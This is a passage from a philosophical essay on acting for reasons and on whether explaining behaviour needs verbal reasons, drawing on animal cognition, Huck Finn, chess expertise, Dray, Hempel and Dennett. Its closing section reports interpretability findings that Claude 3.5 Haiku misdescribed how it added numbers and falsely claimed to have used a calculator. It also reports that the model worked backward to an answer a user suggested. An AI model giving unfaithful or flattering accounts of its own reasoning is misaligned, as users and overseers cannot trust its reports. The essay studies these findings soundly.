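*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, gives figures for what appear to be the same experiments. The 15 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often when the weaker clue came first (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, p < 0.001 for both). Always following the latest clue would not produce this pattern. However, a fixed ranking of clues, with the sight of food first, a rattle second and traces third, would produce the same choices without any weighing of evidence.

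The most relevant experiment in the abstract tested how 22 chimpanzees responded when a discovery undercut their evidence. Some saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple stuck to it, which explained away what they had seen, or a transparent screen, which did not. In a version with sound, the chimpanzees chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often when the discovery undercut their evidence (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001), and there was no sign that it mattered whether they had seen or heard the evidence.

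Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, reply that the new evidence in the *Science* study overrides the old evidence instead of undermining it. Suppose, in an example constructed for this report, that two boxes are equally likely to hold the food and that a rattle raises the probability of the first box to 0.75. If the stone undermines this evidence by merely accounting for the rattle, the probability falls back to 0.5, and the chimpanzee has no more reason to choose one box than the other. If the stone overrides it by showing that the first box never held food, the probability falls to zero, and the chimpanzee should always switch. Both readings predict more switching after a stone than after a leaf, so that comparison alone cannot distinguish between them.

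Another experiment, reported in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), suggests a way to tell. The researchers let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered them a smaller but certain reward in exchange. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went. If researchers made that offer after revealing the stone, an animal whose evidence had merely been undermined should tend to accept, unless it already had some sign that the food was in the second box. An animal that now believed the first box was empty should refuse and go to the second. Jones and Call also found that chimpanzees updated their choices when they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, and suggest that reasoning from "A or B" and "not A" to "B" does not require language.

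Niederl and Virányi have a broader objection to earlier studies, which they call the Acquisition Problem. If an animal learns that a source is unreliable through bad experiences with it, its later caution is no more evidence of reflection than of association. In one of these studies, which Melis and Monsó cite, a person pointed dogs to food reliably, then sometimes pointed to an empty container, then became reliable again. The dogs tended to stop following that person's pointing but still followed a new person's. They may have judged the first person unreliable, or finding the container empty may simply have weakened their association between that person's pointing and food.

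Blakey and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tried to reduce the problem by changing the signal in a study of two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. According to *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, one informant always indicated the right screen and another did so half the time. Both informants then used a new action to indicate a screen. Neither the children nor the animals distinguished between the informants. Two-year-olds may still act for reasons in other situations. A child who fetches a stool to reach the biscuits is acting on the height of the shelf, even if she doesn't distinguish between reliable and unreliable informants.

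Apes' behaviour when they are unsure provides some evidence for a more reflective ability. O'Madagain and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, found that apes and young children looked for more information when a new clue conflicted with an equally strong earlier one. They first checked the place their earlier belief had favoured, which is hard to explain if they were thinking only about the newest clue.

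Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness means being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs", and that changing one's mind when the reason for a belief is defeated is evidence of it. But a chimpanzee that sees the stone may only need to work out what made the noise. That requires thinking about the box and the stone, not about why it believed there was food in the box. Bermúdez could therefore accept the result. Davidson would have more trouble, because he has to explain the animals' orderly changes of mind without attributing beliefs to them.

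### Habits, purposes and reasons

The experiments on belief leave open how to tell acting for a reason from a well-tuned habit. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (Butterfill 2001) addresses this question using an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then make the rat ill so that it becomes averse to the sugar, and withhold the sugar until it has recovered. When the rat returns to the lever, it presses as vigorously as a rat that still likes sugar, but stops once it has encountered the sugar again. Butterfill argues that if an association controlled the pressing, the aversion would have reduced it from the start. The rat seems to have pressed the lever to get sugar because it did not yet know that it disliked it.

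This simplified version leaves open the possibility that the rat first pressed out of habit and was then put off by the unpleasant sugar. Balleine and Dickinson addressed this in 1991 by letting some rats taste the sugar again away from the lever. Those rats later pressed less, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. Christopher Adams had earlier found that this flexibility can disappear with practice. When he made the reward unappealing, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 carried on. So two animals can press the same lever in the same way, one for the sugar and the other out of habit, and an experimenter can tell them apart by changing how much they want the sugar.

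Flexibility about means also matters. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that keeps trying to fly towards nectar even when a barrier plainly blocks its way. A hungry cat stalking a pigeon is more flexible. When it sees a large dog approaching, it gives up, lies down in the sun and watches to see whether the dog will leave. Yet O'Brien supposes that the cat cannot judge that going on would be a mistake. She contrasts it with a hungry child who stops reaching for an apple because she realises it belongs to her friend. The child treats her friend's ownership as a reason to stop, whereas the dog's approach only changes what the cat feels and does.

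Butterfill would classify the cat and the child differently. He argues that some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable, and others because the agent *takes* them to be reasonable. He calls the first "information-based but unreflective" and reserves "actions done for reasons" for the second. People perform both. Suppose you see the last bus about to leave, run for it, and miss it by a wide margin. You may have thought neither that you could reach the door in time nor that the driver might see you and wait. Even so, one of these considerations may explain why you ran, in that you would not have run without it.

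The two kinds of action call for different explanations. Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any sort. Philosophers disagree about what makes one of these facts his reason. Those Butterfill calls Teleologists look at the purpose of the action and the conditions under which it normally succeeds. Those he calls Mentalists look at Ashwin's own view of what justifies buying lilies. Butterfill thinks each group is right about one kind of action. The Teleologist's account fits the rat, which presses intelligently but shows no sign of thinking about why it should. The Mentalist's account is needed for people like Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha while knowing that bad driving won't impress her. We can call this irrational only by judging Tom against his own view of what would impress her, and the normal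 conditions for success don't include that view.

In these terms, the cat may still have a motivating reason. If the cat takes the dog to count against the chase just by responding to it as it does, then it acted in light of the dog's approach. Butterfill would reply that the cat responds to reasons without being aware of them. Much of the disagreement is about when the phrase "for a reason" applies, but he also makes a substantive claim, that people who act for reasons know they could explain themselves if they had to. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* describes a parallel dispute about belief. Some philosophers hold that evidence can justify a belief even if the believer cannot assess that evidence, since requiring an assessment every time leads to a regress. Others, including Robert Brandom and John McDowell, deny that merely responding to evidence is enough for a rational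 belief.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

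Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1974 that Huck's sympathy defeats his bad morality. He thought Huck had arguments for obeying his conscience and only feeling against it. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On the raft, Huck listened to Jim's hopes and fears and came to perceive him as a person much like himself, although he never explicitly draws that conclusion. Arpaly argues that this perception makes Huck unwilling to hand Jim over. If so, he acts for a good reason, Jim's humanity, while sincerely believing that he ought to do the opposite.

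A single lie to two strangers is weak evidence for this, because Huck lies to adults throughout the book. The later scene with the letter is stronger evidence. With nobody pressing him, he writes to tell Jim's owner where Jim is, then remembers their time together and tears the letter up. A habit of dodging awkward questions would not explain that, but general soft-heartedness might. To rule that out, we would want to know whether Huck would have protected a stranger he merely pitied.

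How we word Huck's reason also matters. If someone asked him whether he had lied because Jim trusted him, he might well agree and be ashamed of it. The recognition claim would then stand, because it requires him only to accept that this was his reason, not that it was a good one. If the reason is that Jim is a person with as much right to freedom as anyone, Huck would reject it. Arpaly needs something closer to the second version, or at least a version in which Huck acts because Jim is a person. Her case against the recognition claim is therefore only as strong as the evidence that Huck was responding to more than friendship.

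Huck is a problem for Butterfill too. A Mentalist who judges agents by their own view of what they should do has to call Huck irrational, as she does Tom. Arpaly thinks that people's actions are sometimes more rational than their judgments, and Huck is a convincing example. Butterfill could classify the lie as unreflective, but Huck reflects at length on what to do, reaches the wrong answer and doesn't act on it.

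### Chess at five seconds a move

Skilled people pose a different difficulty, because they may endorse what they do and still be unable to say what prompted it. In "Overcoming the Myth of the Mental" (2005), Hubert Dreyfus argued that beginners follow rules they can state and that experts no longer follow them. A strong chess player sees a position and feels drawn to a move. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had the international master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

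Dreyfus was attacking McDowell, who holds that we use our conceptual abilities throughout perception and action. Dreyfus took expertise to show that we respond to our surroundings in ways that have no conceptual content, and that we use concepts only when we step back to reflect. In "The Return of the Myth of the Mental" (2007), he added the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who fielded brilliantly until he began to think about his throws to first base, and then kept missing.

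McDowell replied in "Response to Dreyfus" (2007) that Knoblauch's trouble shows only that a certain kind of thinking can spoil a skill, not that the skill had nothing to do with reason when he exercised it well. The Kaplan experiment has a similar limit. Adding numbers probably kept Kaplan from working through variations step by step, but he might still have been able to say afterwards why he moved his knight.

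In "What Myth?" (2007), his answer to Dreyfus's first paper, McDowell also denies that people must already have a word for what they experience for its content to be conceptual. People can see far more shades of red than they can name. For McDowell, the content is already conceptual if someone can focus on the shade she sees and make it the content of a concept, perhaps just by saying "that shade". Similarly, a chess player who lacks a term for some feature of a position could point to the board and say that he moved because his opponent's pieces were tangled up like *that*.

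Beth Crandall's interviews with nurses in neonatal intensive care provide some support for the idea that people can act for reasons they are only able to state later. The nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before the tests showed it, and at first many put this down to intuition. By taking them through particular cases in detail, Crandall and a colleague drew out a list of the cues, some of which were not in the medical literature.

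Dreyfus would answer that stepping back changes the thing described, because the player afterwards picks out a feature of the board, whereas at the time he felt only a pull towards a move. Dreyfus is probably partly right, since writing down reasons changed how students rated jam. But we can check a particular description. If the player cites the tangled pieces, we can show him a position in which they are untangled and everything else is as similar as possible. If he no longer feels drawn to the move, he has described what he was responding to, even if his description leaves out how it felt.

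### Wording, recognising and stating a reason

These cases differ in which of three abilities are present, though the verbal requirement treats the three as one: an observer's ability to put the agent's reason into words, the agent's ability to recognise the reason once someone has worded it, and the agent's ability to state it unaided.

| Case | Can an observer word the reason? | Can the agent recognise it? | Can the agent state it? |
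|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee that switches boxes after seeing the stone | Yes, at least roughly | No | No |
| Person running for the bus | Yes | Probably, if someone suggests it | Perhaps not |
| Huck, if Arpaly is right | Yes | Not with his present beliefs | No, he cites weakness |
| Chess master | Partly, with the board in view | Often | Only by pointing, at first |

The chimpanzee fails the recognition test because it cannot understand the statement it would have to accept. Anyone who concludes from this alone that it has no reasons assumes what Davidson tried to prove. Huck's failure is more informative because he understands the statement and would still reject it. The runner poses no problem for the recognition claim but may well be unable to meet the self-understanding claim.

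An observer's explanation may also draw distinctions that the animal does not make. Christopher Krupenye, an animal cognition researcher who took no part in the *Science* study, told Scientific American that he is agnostic about the content of the chimpanzees' reflection (*Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*). They may think mainly in pictures. Even so, "It switched because a stone had made the noise" can be correct about what the animal responded to, and an experimenter can test it with a leaf. In the chess master's case, "his pieces were tangled" instead leaves out distinctions that the master does make.

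## Whether understanding behaviour requires reasons or words

A chess master who can only point at the board seems to understand the position better than many people who could describe it. Anyone who thinks understanding requires verbal reasons has to deny this or say what the master is missing. The requirement combines two demands, for reasons and for words, and each needs its own argument. "The coffee made her restless" explains her behaviour in words but cites a cause rather than a reason, and someone might grasp a reason without having words for it.

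### Explaining in one's own words

Alison Hills makes a detailed case for words in "Understanding Why" (2016). Suppose that one fact, q, explains another, p. According to Hills, someone who understands why p can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in her own words
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, from q′ to p′
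5. give q as the explanation when told that p
6. give q′ as the explanation when told that p′.

Let p be the claim that Ana went left, and q the claim that the board on the left would show her platform. A colleague who can only repeat "she went left because of the board" lacks the fourth ability. If he cannot explain why a traveller walks over to a porter instead, he lacks the sixth.

On Hills's account, the person who understands needs words, so the account supports the self-understanding claim. It doesn't support the observer claim, because none of the six abilities requires q to be a reason. The colleague could have all six with respect to Ana's habit of turning left.

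Hills has applied this approach to morality too. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) notes that most recent work shares Hills's assumption that moral understanding is a kind of understanding why something is so. Dishaw explores the alternative that it is understanding how a consideration bears on what to do. The difference matters for Huckleberry Finn, who can't explain why it would be wrong to hand Jim over because he thinks it would be right. But if Arpaly has read him correctly, he has some grasp of how Jim's being a person bears on what to do, and he shows it when he tears up the letter.

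### The orrery and the machine

In "Understanding without Explanation" (2009), Peter Lipton argued that understanding does not have to be put into words. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may see how planets seem to reverse direction against the stars when one overtakes another, but be unable to put this into words. Lipton's other example is a scientist who becomes expert at using a complicated machine and learns what affects what inside it, but may be unable to say what she has learned.

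Lipton identified understanding with the benefits that an explanation brings, such as knowledge of causes, rather than with the explanation itself. If an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system) can give someone the same knowledge, it can give them understanding. He took explanations to be explicit, so he concluded that there is tacit understanding but no tacit explanation.

He also thought that an explanation could help us understand an event even if it cited something that did not cause the event. Suppose Baker, a boxer, has agreed to lose on purpose to Able in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. The agreement did not cause Able's win, but anyone aware of it knows that Able would have won without the lucky punch. Similarly, suppose Ana went left only to read the board, but would have gone left to avoid her former friend if there had been no board.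 A colleague who knows only about the friend is wrong about her reason but right that moving the board would not have changed where she went.

In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa accepts that Lipton's examples are cases of understanding, but argues that a good explanation would always provide more understanding. He imagines Dan, who knows that flipping a switch makes a device oscillate but has no words for the switch or the device. Emily knows everything Dan does and can also say it in English. She therefore knows what certain sentences refer to, which Khalifa counts as part of understanding the device.

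This last step is doubtful. Emily's extra knowledge is about English. It lets her teach other people and check her beliefs against theirs, but if the device breaks, Dan can work out why just as well. Khalifa replies that words and understanding are hard to separate in practice, citing students who complain that their essays don't reflect how well they understand the subject. Teachers are often right to doubt them, but this is because an essay is usually the best evidence a teacher has of what a student understands.

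Khalifa has a better argument against the view that Dan explains nothing. If Dan were mute and signed "flipping the switch makes it oscillate", he would clearly be explaining. If he flips the switch to show someone what it does, and she knows what he means, he has improvised a sign language. So the verbal requirement should not demand speech. The chess master who points and says "like *that*" meets this relaxed requirement, but an expert who never tries to show anyone anything does not.

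### A silent agent and a scripted one

Suppose Parr and Pezzulo had built their maze agent without its language states. It would still solve the maze but could not answer a query. On Hills's account, it would not understand why the cue was worth visiting, because it could neither follow nor give an explanation. Lipton's account gives more reason to say that it would understand, because its choices would depend on how the cue relates to the reward, much as the scientist's depend on how her machine works.

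But Lipton's scientist understands a machine, and the silent agent would at best understand a maze. Choosing well does not show that the agent also understands its own behaviour. Smith's (2014) proposal in *Explanation, understanding, and control* suggests how an agent could show this understanding without words. For Smith, someone who understands why something is so has a representation of a successful explanation and can use it to form rational intentions in a range of conditions.

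The agent in the earlier constructed example already knew the reward was on the right but visited the cue out of habit, and its probability of going straight to the reward was only 0.07. Suppose it could detect that habit was driving it and cancel the habit by giving each option the same E. With G still at 1 for the right arm, 3 for the cue and 5 for the left arm, that probability would rise to e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about 0.87. If the agent did this only when habit was leading it to a worse option, it would be using a correct explanation of its own behaviour without stating it to anybody.

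The published agent has the opposite problem because it answers from a script. It doesn't meet Hills's demand for an explanation "in her own words", since it recites a sentence that someone else has paired with the move. It also lacks her sixth ability, since it gives the same answer when habit was the cause. Lipton would have no reason to credit it with understanding either, since it can say the sentence without knowing what caused the move. Hills and Lipton therefore disagree only about the silent agent.

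### Dray and the thing to have done

The demand for reasons has a longer history. *Symposium on Understanding People* (Pedrini, Millar and colleagues, 2007) traces the contrast between understanding people and explaining nature to Wilhelm Dilthey in the 1880s. In the twentieth century, this contrast became a dispute about historical explanation. Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that explaining an event means showing that it follows from earlier conditions together with general laws. Historians rarely state any laws, so Hempel regarded their explanations as sketches that further research would have to fill in.

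Dray, in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), replied that historians use a different kind of explanation for what individuals did. He discusses the historian G. M. Trevelyan's explanation of a mistake by Louis XIV. In the summer of 1688, Louis stopped putting military pressure on Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. According to Trevelyan, Louis was annoyed with James II, but had also calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England, which would leave him free to conquer Europe. Louis was wrong about the civil war, but we can see why he acted as he did.

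Dray called this a rational explanation and thought it succeeded because it shows that the withdrawal was "the thing to have done", given what Louis believed and wanted. In the easiest cases, we would have done the same in the agent's place. In harder ones, we have to add beliefs, purposes or principles that we don't share until the action makes sense. Dray thought that even if a law covered everything Louis did, learning it would not give us this kind of understanding.

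Dray requires reasons, but he requires the agent to put very little into words. Louis need not have recited any calculation, aloud or silently. We need only be able to construct the one he would have gone through if he had had time, or if someone had later asked him to account for what he did. Dray adds that an agent may have to do the same to understand his own past action. Historians also cannot just record the reasons an agent reports. They have to be able to "work" the calculation and see that it would have supported the action if things had been as the agent thought.

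### Hempel's added premise

Hempel answered in 1963 that showing an action to be appropriate does not explain why it happened. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) sets out the two forms of explanation that Hempel compared. Applied to Ana, Dray's form is:

1. Ana was in a situation of kind C.
2. In a situation of kind C, the thing to do is to go left.
3. Therefore, Ana went left.

The conclusion doesn't follow. People often fail to do what makes sense, because they are tired, distracted or weak-willed. Hempel's version closes the gap:

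1. Ana was in a situation of kind C.
2. Ana was a rational agent at the time.
3. Any rational agent in a situation of kind C will probably go left.
4. Therefore, Ana went left.

The word "probably" means that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Hempel's premises also describe what agents do, whereas Dray's principle appraises what to do. They consist of a generalisation about how certain agents act and the claim that Ana was one of them. That claim must have some independent content. If "rational" only means that Ana does whatever her situation makes it sensible to do, the generalisation is true by definition and the explanation adds nothing to Dray's.

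Hempel is right that Dray's form leaves out why the action occurred, but the added premise does not fully fix this. When Ana has two reasons to go left, the board and the former friend, and acts on only one, we can describe her situation using either. In both cases, Hempel's premises may all be true and support the conclusion that she went left. They explain why someone like Ana would go left, but not which reason she acted on. Similarly, the minister who taxed sugary drinks could give a sound argument of Hempel's form that mentions only obesity. Davidson's "because" has to connect the action to a particular reason, and a general disposition to be rational does not do that.

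Dray could fairly reply that his historian starts with an action known to have happened and wants to know what the agent saw in it, so she doesn't need to prove that it had to happen. But she does need to know whether the agent actually saw the action that way, and finding a calculation that works doesn't establish this.

### Actions that fit no good reasoning

Dray and Hempel both use rationality to connect an agent's situation with what she did. In *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, Grüne-Yanoff (2008) argues that beliefs and desires can explain an action even when the agent reasons badly.

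In one of his examples, a well-known card experiment, participants see four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check whether every card with an A has an even number on its back. The answer is the A and the 3, since an A behind the 3 would break the rule. Most people turn over only the A. We can explain this by supposing that they reason from "A" to "even number" but neglect the inference from "not an even number" to "not A". This explanation does not show that they were right to leave the 3 unturned.

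Another example is breastfeeding in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Customs were much the same within a village but differed widely between regions, and more babies died where fewer mothers breastfed. Grüne-Yanoff argues that most mothers copied their neighbours without weighing up the custom, even though the evidence was against it and it brought them grief. "She saw that the others did it, so she intended to do it too" explains what such a mother did without showing that it was sensible.

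Dray can answer this, because he lets the historian add an agent's peculiar principles, "no matter what we think of these", and "do as the neighbours do" could be one of them. But if any principle will do, "turn left in every building" could be one too, and Ana's habit would become a reason. To prevent this, Dray would have to require that the agent accepted the principle, not just behaved in accordance with it. The mothers may have accepted theirs. The people who left the 3 alone probably did not accept a principle of ignoring half of logic, and nobody would offer one as their reason.

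### Jaspers and the dog on the convent steps

Hempel had already used a more extreme case to argue that we can explain people's actions without seeing things from their point of view. A historian may be unable to imagine being a "paranoiac" ruler, he wrote, but can still explain some of the ruler's actions by the principles of abnormal psychology.

In *General Psychopathology* (1913), the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers distinguished understanding a mental state from explaining it. We *understand* how one mental state arises from another, as when someone becomes angry because he has been attacked. We *explain* a mental state causally when we link it to something like a brain disease by observing many cases. Jaspers did not think that finding a connection understandable proved it was real. Suicides were most common in spring, for example, even though it is easy to understand why someone might kill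 himself in gloomy autumn weather.

Jaspers's test case was the primary delusion. If a man has felt guilty for weeks and comes to believe that the police are after him, we can follow how the guilt led to the belief. A primary delusion does not emerge from the person's mood or circumstances in any way we can follow. Kurt Schneider, a psychiatrist influenced by Jaspers, described a patient who saw a dog on the steps of a convent. It sat up, looked at him seriously and raised a paw. The patient asked a passer-by whether the dog had done this to him too, and when the man said no, he was certain that he had received a revelation. Jaspers would say that we can look for the cause of such an experience but cannot understand how it arises.

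Suppose the patient then goes into the convent to tell the nuns. He can state his motivating reason and accepts it as his own, so the action meets the verbal requirement. Dray could reconstruct the patient's calculation, because someone who really had received a revelation might well tell the nuns. But we cannot follow how the patient came to believe he had received one. A reason that the agent states and recognises can therefore leave the most puzzling part of his behaviour unexplained, and perhaps only Hempel's abnormal psychology can help with that part.

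The psychologist Brendan Maher challenged Jaspers's division from 1974 onwards. He argued that delusions often result from ordinary reasoning about very strange experiences. Research on Capgras delusion, the belief that a loved one has been replaced by an impostor, gave this some support. Most people sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face than a stranger's, but in the 1990s Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found that patients with the delusion did not. If your wife looked exactly the same but you suddenly felt nothing when you saw her, the thought that she was someone else would at least be comprehensible.

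However, some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack this response without thinking their relatives are impostors. Max Coltheart and others therefore hold that something must also be wrong with how the deluded patients evaluate the thought. A defender of Jaspers could add that a delusion we can trace to a strange experience was never a primary one. This protects his division, but it means we can no longer tell in advance which delusions are primary. Maher's work at least shows that a causal discovery can make a belief understandable. The finding about sweat came from electrodes, and it helps us see how things may look to the patient.

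### Replacing beliefs and desires

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland went much further than Hempel, arguing that our everyday talk of beliefs, desires and reasons is a theory, often called folk psychology, and probably a radically false one. He argued that it explains almost nothing about why we sleep, how we learn, what mental illness is, or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. He added that it had hardly changed since ancient Greece and didn't fit with what neuroscience was finding about the brain. He expected a mature neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced alchemy.

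If Churchland is right, no explanation that cites a reason is strictly true. The observer claim would then imply that nobody has ever understood anything anyone did. Yet Churchland thought that we would come to understand people much better, and he did not assume that the new understanding would be verbal. He speculated that engineers might connect people's brains the way the corpus callosum connects the two halves of one brain, and that spoken language might then disappear.

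Some critics say that Churchland's position defeats itself, because he seems to believe that there are no beliefs. Churchland replied that this objection assumes the theory in dispute. He compared it to arguing that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must lack vital spirit, and so must be dead, which would make the denial meaningless.

A stronger reply is that folk psychology is meant for questions like why a colleague left the meeting, which it answers fairly well, and not for explaining sleep or snowballs. Manson (2004), in *Reason explanation*, questions whether it needs to be a theory at all. On his account, explanations by reasons relieve an agent's puzzlement by passing on the considerations themselves. Suppose Ana's colleague is puzzled that she went left in the station, and he hears that the platforms are listed over there. He has learned something about the station,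 and he can see why that would send her left because he catches trains too. Churchland would say that he is still relying on a tacit theory about what people want, and Manson's approach doesn't refute this. But it makes the comparison with alchemy less natural, since the colleague may be using his own sense of what to do instead of a hypothesis about hidden states.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett defends explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires without requiring that they be found in the brain. We can predict a chess computer's moves from its physics or its design, but it is usually easier to work out which move would be rational given its goals and its knowledge of the position. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The observer ascribes reasons to systems that never state any, so the observer must be able to say what the reasons are, but the agent need not state or recognise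 them.

Dennett illustrates what the intentional stance adds with Martians who can predict every physical event on Earth but know nothing of beliefs. We hear a woman on the telephone tell her husband to pick up a bottle of wine, since he is bringing his boss home to dinner. We predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only through an immense calculation, and they will find our success amazing. Dennett concludes that they are missing a real pattern.

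The stance can seem too generous, because we can also say that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 68 degrees. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes a limit. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. This one mechanism explains everything we would explain by saying what the thermostat wants, so Bennett thinks we should stop saying it. But no single mechanism explains all the behaviour of an animal that seeks food by running, digging, climbing or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These cases are alike in that the animal had evidence that something would get it food, and did it. A biochemist might explain each movement more deeply and still miss this common pattern.

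Bennett's test also separates Ana's habit from her wish to find her platform. "She turns left when she enters a building" links one kind of situation with one kind of movement. Her wish to find the platform might lead her to a board on either wall, to a porter or to her ticket, and only the wish explains what these actions have in common. The maze agent does less well on the test because "visit the cue, then go where it points" describes almost all of its behaviour in its small maze. Bennett would see little need to mention preference or curiosity until its designers gave it a more varied world. Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett accepts this for a creature that always responds to one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement, and most people would probably agree.

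When Ana has two reasons to go left, a single left turn fits both. This is a problem for Bennett's test and the intentional stance, as it is for Dewhurst's appeal to patterns in behaviour.

### Different questions about Ana

Perhaps these writers are answering different questions. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that a why-question asks why one thing happened rather than certain others, and that the alternatives determine what counts as an answer. Ana walked about rather than sitting down because she had drunk too much coffee. She stopped at the board rather than walking past it partly because her visual system registered it. She went left rather than right because she wanted to find her platform. Dray had also denied, in the chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, that every explanation answers a "why" question. For example, someone who thought Ana was still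 in hospital may only want to know how she could have been at the station.

This removes some apparent conflicts. A neuroscientist can explain how Ana recognised the board without casting doubt on her reason, which was that she was looking for her platform. It also explains much of the disagreement between Dray and Hempel, since Dray was asking what Louis saw in his decision and Hempel was asking why that decision occurred rather than another.

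But some of the explanations do compete to answer the same question. The board, the friend or the habit could each explain why she went left rather than right, and if only one of them led her to do so, naming either of the others is a mistake, even if it might answer some other question. Specifying the alternatives more finely helps us decide what to investigate, such as where she goes when the board is on the right, but it doesn't give us the result.

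The fact that we often ask about people's reasons doesn't settle the dispute with Churchland, because a question can rest on a false assumption. "Which demon gave him the fever?" does, and Churchland would say the same of "what was her reason?" To answer him, we have to show that people really do act for reasons.

A defender of the observer claim might narrow it to say that nobody understands what Ana went left *for* without knowing her reason. This is true, but almost by definition, and it does not count against the colleague who wanted to know why she always ends up on the left side of buildings. Even the narrower question does not always call for a reason. If Ana turned left purely out of habit, the correct answer to "what did she go left for?" is "nothing", and a colleague who knows about the habit can give it.

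## Whether language models state the reasons for their outputs

A language model asked why it gave an answer will nearly always produce a reason. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and a model writes explanations the same way it writes everything else. Unlike Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent, which outputs sentences its designers supplied, a language model can explain something in new words and adapt the explanation to a similar case, so it comes much closer to meeting Hills's conditions for understanding. If being able to state a reason were enough for understanding one's own behaviour, these models would understand theirs very well.

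Researchers can check a language model's explanations of its outputs by examining the model's internal activity and changing it while the model runs. Psychologists could not do this with the shoppers they asked to explain their choice of stockings.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 = 95. They looked for "features", which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, and mapped which features strengthened which others. They found two pathways working in parallel.

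One pathway estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for a sum near 92. The other pathway dealt only with the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 fed into one for a sum ending in 5. Neither pathway gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

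The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the sum in this longer exchange, they found the same features as before, so the model had not used the method it described. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process, with nothing in its training to make the two agree.

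This evidence is indirect, because the researchers traced the calculation through what *Circuit Tracing* (2025) calls a "replacement model", which substitutes more interpretable approximations for some of the original model's parts. But they also tested the last-digit feature in the original model by having it complete the citation of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the article's year was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

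Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examines three mid-sized models and argues that they represent numbers on a helix and add them by a method similar to turning a clock's hands. Because a helix climbs as it winds, a number's position on it could encode both its rough size and its last digit. This may be the same method described differently, but it doesn't involve carrying the 1.

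Suppose two people add 36 and 59 in their heads. One works column by column and, when asked, correctly says that she carried the 1. The other adds 36 to 60 and takes 1 away, but tells his old teacher that he carried the 1, because that is how she taught him to explain sums. If he believes it, he is confabulating. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer is wrong in the same way, because it describes a method the model didn't use. The method it did use can be put in ordinary words. People can say "It's about 92 and it ends in 5", and many check their arithmetic like this, so the wrong answer can't be excused on the grounds that people can't report what their neurons are doing either.

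The model's account does explain something, because carrying the 1 shows that 95 is correct. In Wittgenstein's terms, it describes a way to reach the result, though not the way the model took. It gives a normative reason for answering 95, but not a motivating one. The model may even understand why 36 and 59 make 95, since it can probably explain the method in several ways and apply it to other numbers, but that is different from understanding how it arrived at 95.

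The steps a model writes down are sometimes the ones it used. In the same research, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, and it did so by taking the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it did not have one. When a user suggested an answer to a problem of this kind, it chose intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader would have trouble telling from the text alone which of these explanations was faithful.

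### Unmentioned hints

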